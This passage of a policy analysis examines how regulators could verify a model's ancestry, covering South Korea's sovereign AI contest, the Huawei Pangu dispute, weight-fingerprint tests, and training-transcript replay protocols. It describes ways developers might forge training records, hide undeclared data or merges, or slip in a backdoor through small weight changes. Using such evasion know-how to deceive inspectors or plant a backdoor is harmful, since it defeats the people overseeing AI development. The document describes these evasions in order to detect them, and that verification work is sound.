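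The licence condition might indirectly rule out some teacher models. Several AI companies forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, so a Korean team that broke this rule could end up in a dispute with a foreign supplier. The ministry wanted models free of outside control. But DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that explicitly permits distillation, so a team could train a randomly initialized network on trillions of tokens generated by R1 and still satisfy every condition the ministry announced in January.

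The Korean definition, which doesn't cover teacher models, may be sensible for national independence. If DeepSeek withdrew R1, a Korean company would still have its own weights and the experience of training them. Drafters who borrowed the definition for a moratorium exemption would have to add a separate rule about teachers, because a student model can learn language and reasoning from a teacher's text wherever its starting weights came from.

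### The rounds after January

The start-up Motif Technologies eventually took the empty fourth place. On 18 August the ministry eliminated it despite its strong results on global benchmarks and kept the same three teams as in January (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). In January the ministry had refused to publish individual companies' scores, except LG's. In August it released more scores after complaints about a "blind evaluation" (Money Today, 2026, *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models*).

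*Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (The Asia Business Daily, 2026) reported in January that the ministry planned to score independence by degree in the second round. Points are a natural way to rank companies by how much of the work they did themselves. But in a moratorium exemption, points would let an applicant offset descent from a general-purpose model with good results elsewhere, so ancestry would have to remain a pass-or-fail condition.

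A rule requiring random weights for every training run would forbid ordinary upgrades, as it would have forbidden Evo 1.5. *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* (이, 2026) reports that in November LG offered free access to K-EXAONE 2.5, which it made by training K-EXAONE 2.0 further. LG says that eight weeks of work raised the model's combined score on 24 measures by more than 70%. Whether K-EXAONE 2.5 counts as independent depends on whether the earlier model was also LG's work. Under an exemption, an inspector would have to check every earlier version to find out whether any was a general model.

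The contest had already changed in October. The ministry had planned to choose the final two teams by the end of 2026, but now expects to do so in mid-February 2027. *국가대표 AI '투트랙' 재편…프런티어 AI에 4.7조 출자 추진* (조, 2026) reports that the government has also budgeted 4.7 trillion won for a separate attempt at a world-leading model, including 3.9 trillion for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. The original project will focus more on models for industry. In September, Naver beat a group led by SK Telecom to win a separate government project to build a cybersecurity model (The Korea Times, 2026).

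Companies in the contest have complained about the shifting plans. One told 세계일보, in *'독파모' 산업특화 재편… 챗GPT 맞설 프런티어 모델 키운다*, that firms bear the whole risk when policy changes after they have committed large resources. Ryu replied that the project had always chased a moving target and that the ministry has to adjust its goals and methods at each stage. That is a fair answer about performance targets, which go out of date within months, but it is less convincing for a rule about ancestry, because a laboratory can't change a model's starting weights partway through a run without losing the work already done.

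## The Pangu dispute and tests of shared ancestry

South Korea's ministry could demand training logs because the teams wanted its chips. A regulator who suspects that a laboratory has hidden a general ancestor may have only the finished weights, and would have to determine from them whether an older model's weights went into the new one. Researchers have built several tests for this, and a public accusation against the Chinese technology company Huawei shows why such a test needs a known error rate.

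### The accusation against Huawei

At the end of June 2025 Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a general language model with 72 billion parameters. On 4 July a group calling itself HonestAGI posted an analysis on GitHub claiming that the model was derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only some of the model's blocks. A developer can build such a model by upcycling, which means copying the blocks of a finished ordinary model and training the result further. HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had upcycled Qwen2.5-14B instead of training from scratch.

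Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. Each layer of a language model has four attention matrices, which control how the model uses earlier tokens. The team calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each matrix, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. This gave four lists per model, each with one number per layer. The team calculated the correlation between two models' lists, which is 1 when the numbers rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 when they have no consistent relationship.

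Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had correlations of 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973 for the four kinds of matrix, an average of 0.927. Among twelve models the team compared, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The method also found strong similarities between models with a documented relationship, including a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba made by upcycling an older Qwen model.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day. It said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*. Alibaba did not immediately comment, and Reuters could not find out who was behind HonestAGI. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that the analysis soon disappeared from GitHub, although an archived copy survived.

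HonestAGI also pointed to a copyright notice in Huawei's published code that names the Qwen team. Huawei replied that it follows open-source licences and marks borrowed code clearly, according to zhangxinyue (2025), in *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model After Allegations of Copying Alibaba's*. The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, but it doesn't show that Huawei reused any weights.

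Nobody has publicly settled the Pangu dispute. Upstage answered a similar accusation in South Korea by showing its logs and early checkpoints, but Huawei's reported statement included neither.

### Why 0.927 is hard to interpret

Commenters on Chinese forums objected that standard deviations are not enough to establish that two models are related. Two models can have very similar lists without sharing a single weight, as in this invented example with four layers:

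| Layer | Model A's standard deviation | Model B's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.041 |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.044 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.049 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.060 |

The correlation is high (0.996) because both lists rise with depth, fastest at the end. If a common training recipe tends to produce this shape, independently trained models will often correlate highly.

In Yoon and colleagues' own results, correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. They attribute the range to natural variation among models that share infrastructure and methods. If Alibaba trained some of those models from separate random weights, similar methods alone may be able to produce a score close to Pangu's. Huawei could have followed a published Qwen recipe closely without copying the weights.

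Twelve models make only 66 pairs, and most of the models the team lists come from the Qwen and Llama families. The team doesn't report a false-positive rate, which is how often the method identifies unrelated models as related. To estimate that rate, the team would have needed many pairs of models with separate random starts, including pairs with similar designs and training data.

The team also cites Pangu as evidence that the method still works after heavy retraining, because Huawei says it trained the model on 13 trillion tokens. This argument is circular because it assumes Pangu started from Qwen.

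A regulator checking a model against many possible ancestors would need a test with a very low false-positive rate. Suppose an inspector compares an honest applicant's protein model with 1,000 general models. A 1% false-positive rate would produce ten false matches on average. At a rate of one in a million, only about one honest applicant in 1,000 would get any false match.

### Testing for separate random starts

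*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test with a false-positive rate that the user can choose. The test calculates a p-value, the probability of finding at least as much similarity between two models if they began from independent random weights. An inspector who reports a match only when the p-value is below one in a million will wrongly report a match for one in a million unrelated pairs.

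The test relies on the order of a network's units. Models trained from separate random starting weights order their units differently, while a copy normally keeps the original order even after fine-tuning.

In the simplest version, the researchers shuffle the units of one model 99 times without changing what the model does. They check whether the original order resembles the other model more than the shuffled orders do. For unrelated models, the original order is equally likely to come anywhere in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of coming first. With only 99 shuffles, the p-value can't be lower than 0.01.

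A faster version pairs every unit in a layer of one model with a similar unit in the same layer of the other. It then measures how well the two orders agree, using Spearman's rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6 × (the sum of d²) / (h × (h² − 1)),

where h is the number of units and d is the difference between the positions of two paired units. Suppose a layer has five units, and the first three pair with the units in the same positions while the last two are swapped. The sum of d² is 2, so r is 0.9. A random pairing would do at least this well 5 times in 120, which is weak evidence. Real layers have thousands of units, so an equally good match would be practically impossible by chance.

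The researchers then combine the layers' p-values by Fisher's method. They add the logarithms of the p-values, multiply the sum by −2, and compare the result with its known distribution for unrelated models. If each of 32 layers gave an unremarkable p-value of 0.1, the combined p-value would be less than 2 in 100 million.

Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on 21 models with the same design as the 7-billion-parameter Llama. These make 210 pairs, of which 69 share an ancestor and 141 don't. Both versions of the faster test, one using weights and the other internal signals, identified all 69 related pairs. The table gives some of the results for Llama 2 and compares the models' outputs. A lower number in the third column means more similar outputs.

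| Model compared with Llama 2 | Descended from Llama 2? | Difference in outputs (logarithm) | p-value from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original LLaMA | No | −11.10 | 0.60 |
| Amber | No | −10.69 | 0.36 |
| OpenLLaMA | No | −8.38 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | −10.87 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Code Llama | Yes | −10.62 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma | Yes | −10.24 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

The most relevant case for a protein model is Llemma, a mathematics model that descends from Llama 2 through Code Llama. The two stages of further training used 750 billion tokens, nearly twice the 400 billion in the hypothetical protein run, and the test still detected the relationship easily. However, the training data was much closer to ordinary text than protein sequences are. Nobody seems to have published the same test on a language model retrained on hundreds of billions of amino acids.

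*SELF* (2025), which describes another weight-based test, also reports that heavy training in a different field did not make a descendant look unrelated. The test measured distances of less than 21 between descendants of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5-7B and their ancestors, and more than 34 for ten unrelated models. The wide gap is encouraging, but ten unrelated models are too few to establish a false-positive rate of one in a million.

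The exact p-values in Zhu and colleagues' test come from a mathematical argument instead of a count of past errors. They are valid whatever data the models trained on, as long as the training method treats all units alike, which standard methods do. The two models must also have the same design, so this version of the test couldn't compare Pangu's experts with Qwen's ordinary layers.

### Models with different designs

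For such cases, Zhu and colleagues built a second test that compares the internal signals of two models and can locate a shared part inside a larger model. For example, it found which layers Meta had kept when it cut down the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to make the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. An inspector could use the test to check a protein model made by shrinking a chatbot, or to find a borrowed component like the encoder in Naver's model.

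The results of this second test are not exact p-values, although they behaved like p-values on the 141 unrelated pairs. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random weights, a kind of comparison missing from the Pangu analysis. After 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens, the test gave 0.809, 0.443, 0.343 and 0.027. The last result could easily be chance, since one value in 20 should fall below 0.05. But the values fell steadily as training continued, and commercial models train on trillions of tokens, so a regulator should repeat the experiment with a much longer training run before relying on the test.

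Both Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B have public weights, so anyone with suitable hardware could apply this test to them. Even a tiny p-value wouldn't show how the two models are related, because Zhu and colleagues' tests can detect that two models' weights share an origin but can't establish which model came first or whether both descend from a third.

### modelDNA and its list of candidates

An inspector who doesn't know which ancestor to look for needs a library of possible ancestors. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a free tool with a library of 37 general models. The tool samples between 100 and 300 megabytes of a model's weights instead of downloading about 15 gigabytes, and produces a result in about two minutes on an ordinary computer. It combines four kinds of evidence, including the standard deviations used in the Pangu dispute and a direct comparison of weights at the same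 positions.

The tool reports a match when its estimated probability is at least 0.90, and treats anything from 0.50 to 0.90 as suggestive but unresolved. Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on 15 models whose developers had documented their ancestry, with eight possible parents. The tool identified the correct parent for all 13 models they scored, and made no false matches in 107 comparisons between models from different families.

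These are good results from a small test. If the tool's true false-positive rate were 2.8%, it would still have about a one-in-20 chance of making no errors in 107 independent comparisons. These comparisons reuse the same models, so they provide even less information. At a 2.8% rate, an inspector who compared an honest applicant's model with 1,000 general models would get about 28 false matches. Likewise, a tool that missed one descendant in five would still identify all 13 descendants more than 5% of the time.

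Bin Adil and Aamir left two difficult models out of the score and tested them separately. One was SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had expanded an existing model from 32 layers to 48. The tool returned "no match" and reported that the number of layers differed. That result was correct under the tool's rules, but an inspector who read only the verdict would have wrongly concluded that SOLAR-10.7B had no known ancestor. The other was a copy with its weights rounded to 4 bits. The tool gave no verdict on it but still ranked the true parent first.

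The tool can also estimate the recipe for a merge. Suppose someone has merged models A and B, and an inspector looks at two positions in the weights:

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.53 | −0.26 |
| Model B | 0.47 | −0.18 |
| Suspected merge | 0.515 | −0.24 |

The inspector looks for a share α that satisfies

suspect − B ≈ α × (A − B).

Both positions give α = 0.75, so the suspect looks like 75% A and 25% B. If the second weight had been −0.20, it would have given α = 0.25, which doesn't match the first position. modelDNA makes the same calculation at about 500,000 positions for each kind of matrix and finds the shares that fit best overall.

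For Monarch-7B, the developer had published the parents' shares as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But it labelled the result ambiguous, because two of the parents were very similar and the merging method had added a lot of noise. The tool labels a model a merge only if the mixture removes at least 30% of the error left by the best single parent, and here it removed only 21.9%. A sibling of one parent can reach about 25% by chance, so a lower threshold would produce false accusations.

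The calculation only works if the inspector supplies the right candidates. AlphaMonarch-7B descends from Monarch-7B, and when Monarch was on the list, the tool correctly assigned it the whole share. When Bin Adil and Aamir listed the grandparents but not Monarch, the tool gave one grandparent a share of 0.44. The tool correctly did not classify AlphaMonarch as a merge, but the 0.44 reflected distant ancestry rather than a proportion in any merge recipe.

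A list of public models would leave out the ancestors that a regulator may care about most, because companies often keep the weights of their strongest models private. A regulator could require those companies to submit fingerprints. A modelDNA fingerprint is about 1.5 megabytes, so it reveals only a small fraction of a large model's weights. But a bigger library would increase the risk of chance matches. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a newer weight test, tries it on 29 pairs of models, and lists chance matches in large registries and merged models as problems that need more study.

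### Testing outputs alone

If a laboratory refuses to hand over its weights, an inspector may only be able to send the model prompts and compare its answers with those of possible ancestors. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, propose a method that returns a set of likely ancestors instead of a single best guess. For each prompt, it measures the distance between the suspect model's answer and each candidate's. It then shuffles these distances among the candidates many times to test whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain. If it is, the method adds that candidate to the set, removes it from the pool and repeats the test on the rest.

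Qiu and colleagues tested this on a collection of 455 models with up to 3 billion parameters. When a pool of 50 candidates contained two true ancestors, the method found both in 96% of cases. The average set contained 2.1 models, so roughly one or two unrelated models were included in every ten sets. The guarantee in the title applies to missed ancestors, not to the number of unrelated models in the set, and it requires a large number of prompts.

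These error rates probably wouldn't hold for a protein model. Qiu and colleagues define an ancestor as a model that someone has customised fairly lightly, and their prompts are unfinished sentences. A model trained on 400 billion amino acids may respond to an English sentence with nonsense whatever its ancestry. An inspector could use protein sequences as prompts, but then two unrelated protein models might give similar answers because they had learned the same biology.

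Zhu and colleagues' results for Llama 2 show the same weakness in ordinary language models. The outputs of the original LLaMA, which they count as independent, were more similar to Llama 2's than those of any descendant in the table. Output comparisons can help an inspector decide which laboratories to investigate, but an exemption should require access to the weights.

### Evidence from the parent's owner

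The owner of a suspected parent may have evidence that nobody else has. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, describe a test in which the owner gives a trusted authority the parent model, its original random weights and a set of test inputs. The authority also obtains the suspect's weights, through a court if necessary. It then builds a third network:

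new weight = parent's random starting weight + parent's final weight − suspect's weight.

If a weight started at 0.10 in the parent and ended at 0.50, and the same weight is 0.65 in the suspect, the new network gets −0.05. This network is supposed to represent what changed between the parent and the suspect. The authority runs all three networks on the test inputs and checks whether the suspect's knowledge and the change together account for the parent's knowledge. Shang and colleagues describe this as a necessary condition for descent, so failing the check rules out descent, but passing it doesn't prove descent.

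Shang and colleagues also consider false claims, in which someone tries to pass off their model as the parent of another group's work. A moratorium could encourage such claims, because a company might want to delay a competitor's exemption. The method assumes that a platform keeps the parent's records, so that the claimant can't alter them later.

An exemption could not depend on this evidence alone, because the owner of a general model might have deleted its starting weights or might itself be the laboratory applying for the exemption. In the Pangu case, Alibaba would have had to supply the records, and it had not commented when Reuters reported the story. A regulator could avoid this problem by requiring developers of large general models to deposit their starting weights, or the random seed and code that generate them, before training.

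### Why distillation doesn't show in the weights

None of the weight tests can detect a teacher model, because distillation doesn't copy the arrangement of the teacher's units. Zhu and colleagues count a student and its teacher as independent if they began from separate random weights. Bin Adil and Aamir say no method that compares weights can detect distillation.

In Lee and colleagues' experiment with English and Korean, for example, a weight test should match the bilingual model to the student that started with copied weights, but not to the student that started with random ones. The test would also fail to detect inherited capability if a laboratory trained a randomly initialized network on trillions of tokens written by a chatbot.

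(Some models that people call distilled do share weights with their teachers. Zhu and colleagues' second test found a clear match between GPT-2 and DistilGPT2, presumably because the developers of DistilGPT2 had also copied some of GPT-2's weights.)

An inspector looking for a teacher model needs other evidence, such as the training data, the code that generated that data, payments for access to a model, or the records of the company that ran the model. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI alleged that other developers had distilled their models on a large scale. A company that suspects this can look for many accounts under common control sending huge numbers of similar prompts. Such records could show that somebody collected the answers, but not that a particular model was trained on them.

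Much distillation is also legitimate. Developers distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and FutureHouse openly used DeepSeek-R1's answers to train ether0. Whether a customer broke a company's terms of service or competes with it may matter to the company, but not to a moratorium. The regulator would need to know whether the teacher was a general model and what the student learned from it. Account records would not help if the laboratory ran an openly released teacher on its own chips, because no outside company would have seen the prompts.

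### Acting on a match

A strong match between an applicant's protein model and a general model would justify suspending the exemption and demanding the full training records. If the applicant had declared that the protein model started from random weights, the regulator could reasonably treat that declaration as false unless the applicant gave a good explanation for the match.

The two models could match even if the applicant's protein model doesn't descend from the general model. The general model's developers might have built it partly from the protein model, or both might come from an older DNA model with no general model in its ancestry. Dated checkpoints and file fingerprints could support either account. The match might also be limited to a small encoder for microscope images, which calls for a different response from a match across every layer.

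If the rule forbids general ancestors, a confirmed match is enough to refuse the exemption. If the rule is about capability, the match is a reason to run a relearning test. The match alone doesn't show that the protein model has kept any general capability, since an ancestry test may still detect the ancestor after the model has lost the ability to use language.

The strength of the match a regulator requires should depend on what it plans to do with the result. Bin Adil and Aamir set a high threshold because they consider a false public accusation worse than a missed descendant. A regulator could privately ask for more records on the basis of a much weaker match, since a mistake would take an honest laboratory only a few days of work. It should require a very small p-value and confirmation from a second method before refusing an exemption or imposing a fine.

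The absence of a match would justify a much weaker conclusion. It is evidence only that the model's weights didn't come from the candidates the inspector checked, and only if the test works on models of that design and size. Yoon and colleagues don't guarantee their method below a billion parameters, and some useful protein models, such as PoET-2, are far smaller. A determined developer can also defeat these tests by altering a model.

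If a sound test found no resemblance to a particular public model, a regulator could reasonably drop an accusation that rested only on that resemblance. But it shouldn't grant an exemption on that basis, because the laboratory could have started from a private model or distilled a general-purpose one. The applicant would still have to provide evidence of what the model started from.

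## Replaying a training run from its random start

An applicant could supply that evidence by recording the training run in enough detail for an inspector to repeat parts of it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) calls this record a training transcript. It contains the code and settings, the training data in order of use, and the checkpoints saved during the run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) turned the idea into a protocol and tested it on small language models.

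Both papers build on proof of learning, an earlier scheme that lets developers prove they own a model. It only has to defeat thieves who want to spend less than the original training cost. An inspector, however, faces a developer who knows the true training history and might pay twice the cost of training for a convincing false one. Logs alone are also weak evidence. *SciCheck* (2026) cites later work in which forged logs passed the original proof-of-learning check and cost less to make than honest training.

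### The protocol step by step

Suppose the laboratory with 400 billion amino-acid tokens follows the protocol from the start. Before training, it fixes its data, settings and code, and gives the inspector a hash of each. It can't choose the random seed freely, because Choi and colleagues derive the seed from the data:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r),

where H is a public hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the training examples, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer picks so that it can try several starts. Public generators then turn the seed into the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one letter of one protein would change both completely.

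The laboratory saves a checkpoint after every 4 billion tokens of training, which divides the run into 100 segments. Each checkpoint of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 100 gigabytes, including the running averages that the training program needs to resume, so the whole set takes up about 10 terabytes.

After training, the inspector recalculates the seed and the starting weights, and rejects the transcript if they don't match the first checkpoint. The inspector then runs some cheap tests on every segment. The most original one relies on the fact that a model is briefly better at examples it has just seen. Choi and colleagues measure this as

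memorization of an example = average error on held-out examples − error on that example.

The inspector samples 1% of a segment's examples and calculates how much the model's memorization of each rose between the checkpoints before and after the segment. If the segment's data were no different from the rest of the training set, memorization should rise by more than the median amount for about half the samples. If it does so for 65 out of 100, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is below 0.2%, so the later checkpoint probably came from training on those data. The inspector also checks that the weights moved about as far as in neighbouring segments and that the error on held-out examples changed smoothly.

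Finally, the inspector re-runs every suspicious segment and a few random ones. Each re-run begins at the reported checkpoint and uses the declared code and data. The inspector compares the result with the next reported checkpoint:

difference = (distance from re-run to reported weights) / (average distance that the two runs moved).

If both runs moved the weights by 10 units and ended 0.2 apart, the relative difference is 0.2/10, or 0.02. Choi and colleagues don't give a single tolerance for all models. An inspector can set one by repeating an honest segment several times and measuring how much the resulting weights differ.

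Random re-runs alone would often miss falsified segments. If the laboratory falsified 10 of its 100 segments, re-running five at random would catch it about 42% of the time, and re-running 20 about 90% of the time. If it falsified only one, the chances would be 5% and 20%. The inspector therefore also needs the tests that take little enough compute to run on every segment.

### What fixes the first weights

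The easiest forgery is to claim that the finished model was the random start and that no training took place. A subtler one is to choose starting weights that pass statistical tests of randomness but are close to the weights the forger wants to reach. The inspector can defeat both by recalculating the starting weights from the seed, which avoids having to judge whether they look random.

Shavit proposed seeded starts partly to stop developers from reporting one long run as many short ones, each "initialized" where the last one ended. This would close the gap in the MIRI draft's rule on successive runs. The seed also prevents a laboratory from secretly giving a protein model the same starting weights as an existing general teacher. Shared starting weights could help hidden traits pass between the two models.

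A developer could conceivably start from genuinely random weights and choose data that steer the model towards a general model's weights. It would need to know the weights at each step to choose the data for that step, but the protocol fixes the data and their order beforehand. Choi and colleagues also argue informally that training from a random start is extremely unlikely to end near a chosen set of weights, because a network's units can be reordered in so many ways without changing what it computes. They acknowledge that the argument fails for some simple networks, such as one with a single linear layer, which reaches nearly the same weights from any start.

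An exempt model could also start from the final weights of an earlier model that has a verified transcript. The inspector can check that the new run's first checkpoint has the same hash as the old run's last one. The new data then produce a new seed, which sets only the order of the data. This would permit upgrades like Evo 1.5, if the earlier Evo model had a transcript.

### What the experiments found

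Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on 8.8 billion tokens, using about 1/3,000 as much computation as the protein run. They simulated four kinds of deception.

| Deception | Simulation | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Joining two runs | Switched to another run's checkpoints after the ninth | The weights jumped, and later checkpoints had not memorized the earlier data |
| Hiding the join | Averaged two distant checkpoints in changing proportions to invent the ones between | The invented checkpoints had not memorized the data claimed for them |
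| Leaving out declared data | Skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the data | Too few of the declared examples showed memorization |
| Adding undeclared data | Added 50% more web text, or 5% of computer code, to one segment | The weights moved further than in nearby segments, and a re-run ended elsewhere |

Undeclared data are the biggest concern for an exemption, because a laboratory could mix English text into a protein run. The memorization test can't detect this, since the inspector doesn't have the hidden examples. Choi and colleagues warn that their other tests would also miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments. In the NeurIPS version of their paper, which is more cautious than the preprint, they claim only that large additions, or additions of a different kind of data, visibly change the weights. English text might be easier to spot in a protein run, because it differs from protein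 sequences much more than code differs from web text, but the team tested only language models.

The lighter tests take 1.3% of the original training computation. The inspector has to measure the error on four 1% samples, and measuring the error on an example takes about a third as much computation as training on it. Re-running five of the 100 segments would add 5%. For the protein model, the total is about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or less than a day on 16 H100s by the MIRI commentary's estimate.

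The protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates its training data during the run and the developer can't hash that data in advance. A chemistry model trained with reinforcement learning, like ether0, would need a different method. The protocol also wouldn't catch very small changes to the weights, which could hide a backdoor (a secret trigger for forbidden behaviour). Choi and colleagues also worry that a developer could disguise a large change by secretly lowering the learning rate.

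### Why identical runs differ

Inspectors need a tolerance because two runs with the same code, data and seed don't end at exactly the same weights. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008 and ends with 1.01. *Verde* (2025) explains that different chips often add the same numbers in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026) reports that even a single chip's results can vary with how it schedules its work. Each training step starts from the previous step's result, so the runs gradually drift apart.

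*Verde* removes the differences between chips by forcing them to do operations in the same order. An honest re-run then matches exactly, but the fixed order adds about 60% to the time needed to train a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. At that rate, the protein run would take over three weeks instead of two on 16 H100s. *OVIG* (2026) notes that exact replay is hard to use in training systems optimized for speed. *Hawkeye* reproduces the AI chip's numerical behaviour on an auditor's ordinary processor. It also describes an earlier proposal to round intermediate results before the differences can build up. *TAO* (2025) accepts differences within a tolerance set for each type of operation, but it checks a model's outputs instead of its training.

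In *Training Witnesses* (September 2026), Liu and Sharma proposed recording every training step instead of only occasional checkpoints. At each step, their program multiplies the weights by a fixed set of random directions and stores a hash of the result, along with a hash of the data. It signs these records in a chain, so nobody can alter one without breaking the chain. It also re-runs a random sample of the steps. On a model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

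Liu and Sharma criticise Choi and colleagues' approach for its low rate of detecting added data. In their own system, any undeclared update counts as a false step. If each step has a 1% chance of being re-run, a developer who falsifies 500 steps has a 0.99⁵⁰⁰ chance, or about 0.7%, of escaping detection. But their practical version relies on an obfuscated program on the developer's own machines, and they assume that the developer can't forge its behaviour. That assumption seems reasonable for a research group that wants a place on a leaderboard, but much less so for a government with skilled hackers.

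Shavit points out that developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one. An exemption could start with checkpoint tests that take little compute and reserve exact replay for the largest runs, or for applicants whose results fall near the tolerance.

### Copied weights, teachers and merges

Copied starting weights are easier to catch than distillation or merging. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would license training data, describes the problem of a developer training on its own private data first and on the trust's data afterwards. If a protein laboratory started from a general checkpoint, the first weights in its training transcript would not match those the seed produces. The laboratory could begin the transcript with the correct random weights and switch to the checkpoint later, but the transcript would then join two separate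 runs. Inspectors should therefore always re-run the first segment, where a switch would be most useful to the developer.

A verified random start also means the regulator doesn't have to find every model the laboratory has trained. In Shavit's wider system, chips save hashed snapshots of the weights in their memory, and inspectors check a random sample of chips for undeclared runs. For an owner of 100,000 chips, he estimates that about 770 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP within a month. By the same formula, catching a run as small as the protein model's would take about 400,000 inspections a year. If the applicant has to prove where its weights came from, a hidden model can contribute to them only by supplying data.

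Replay doesn't reveal whether a general model generated the training data. If one wrote half the protein sequences, the files, seed and checkpoints could all be genuine, and every re-run would match. Training on a teacher's probabilities is harder to hide, because either the training program loads the teacher, which the inspector will notice, or the saved probabilities are among the files. If the laboratory leaves both out, the re-run will end at different weights.

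Each data source therefore needs its own record. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) lists useful fields, including where the data came from, whether they are real or synthetic, and the prompt and seed behind any synthetic data. For natural proteins, a laboratory could also give the database entry, the organism and the date of sequencing. For synthetic data, it should name the model that generated them and give the hash of its weights. An inspector could then rerun that model on a sample of the prompts and compare the output with the synthetic data.

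These records can be false, and a hash proves only that a file hasn't changed since the laboratory hashed it. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) lists fingerprints and watermarks as further ways to trace data, but a watermark helps only if the teacher's operator added one. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses source records to establish which datasets a developer may use and proofs of training to establish which batches it used. For protein data, inspectors could also pick a sample of the organisms and ask the institutions named in the records whether they sequenced them.

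A merge during the run changes the weights in a way that training on the declared data can't reproduce. The weights probably jump, and the averaging experiment showed that spreading the merge over several invented checkpoints fails the memorization test. Random re-runs are much weaker evidence against merges, because a merge needs only one false step. An inspector who has a 1% chance of re-running each step would miss the false one 99 times out of 100, so an exemption should also require a check on the size of every change.

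A declared merge is easy to check, but the merged model has two parents, and each of them needs a verified transcript.

### Ancestors without records

It is reasonable to require a transcript for every ancestor of a model trained after the rule takes effect. Copied weights can then be traced back to a verified random start, and data to a measurement or a human author. But existing models can't meet this standard, because their developers would have had to derive the random seed from the data before training.

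Some older models have partial records. EleutherAI, a research group, published the data order for its Pythia models along with many checkpoints. Choi and colleagues, who hadn't trained the models, found the expected pattern of memorization in them. An inspector could run the same test on an older DNA model if its developer had kept enough files. This would be good evidence that the developer trained on the declared data between the surviving checkpoints, but it couldn't rule out a general ancestor before the first one.

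A regulator therefore has to decide which older models to accept as ancestors.

| Rule | Older models it accepts as ancestors | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts only | None | Needs no judgement about old models | Excludes useful scientific models |
| Register | Those the regulator has examined and listed | Keeps narrow models such as Evo 2 in use | One mistake affects every descendant |
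| Cut-off date | All that existed by a set date | Easy to understand and apply | Accepts existing general models |

Accepting only full transcripts would be expensive for some fields. For example, the Arc Institute would have to train Evo 2 again from a seeded start before anyone could build an exempt model on it, and that run would exceed the MIRI draft's highest limit.

A simple cut-off date would defeat the purpose of the exemption, since the general models that people can download today would all qualify. If governments announced the date in advance, developers would also rush to finish stronger models before it. Files are easy to backdate, so a developer would need proof that a model existed before the cut-off, such as a hash deposited with the regulator.

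The register is the best of these options if it stays short. The regulator would list a model's hash only after examining its surviving records and data and running a relearning test for language. Any older model not on the list would be treated as general, so a missing record would count against the applicant. The regulator would also need the power to remove a model and review its descendants if new evidence appeared.

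A cutoff date is still useful alongside the register. Laboratories could apply to list models trained before that date, but would need a transcript for newer ones. Without the date, a laboratory could skip the protocol and ask for a listing afterwards. The register should also include specialised models that supply data. Otherwise, the predicted structures in the AlphaFold database would have no acceptable source.

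### Secrecy between rival states

A full transcript contains the weights, the data and the code, which is nearly everything a competitor would want to steal. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors from both the United States and China would see the code and data for large runs, and either government might refuse to open its best laboratories to such inspection.

Shavit's solution is a small computing cluster that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage. The laboratory first gives the inspectors only hashes of its transcript, and the inspectors choose which segments to check. The laboratory then loads the files for those segments into the cluster, which checks that they match the hashes, re-runs the segments and reports only whether they passed. Without showing the files to anyone, the cluster could also test whether they contain only protein sequences.

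The cluster would need chips similar to the laboratory's, and Shavit suggests that each type of chip may need its own cluster. This is awkward if one country trains on chips that the other can't buy or doesn't trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses exact replay between states for running models. It suggests that the states agree on a rounding procedure and repeat any calculation that gives a large mismatch. It also cites rates of up to about 30 memory errors per billion device-hours, so hardware faults should rarely cause problems.

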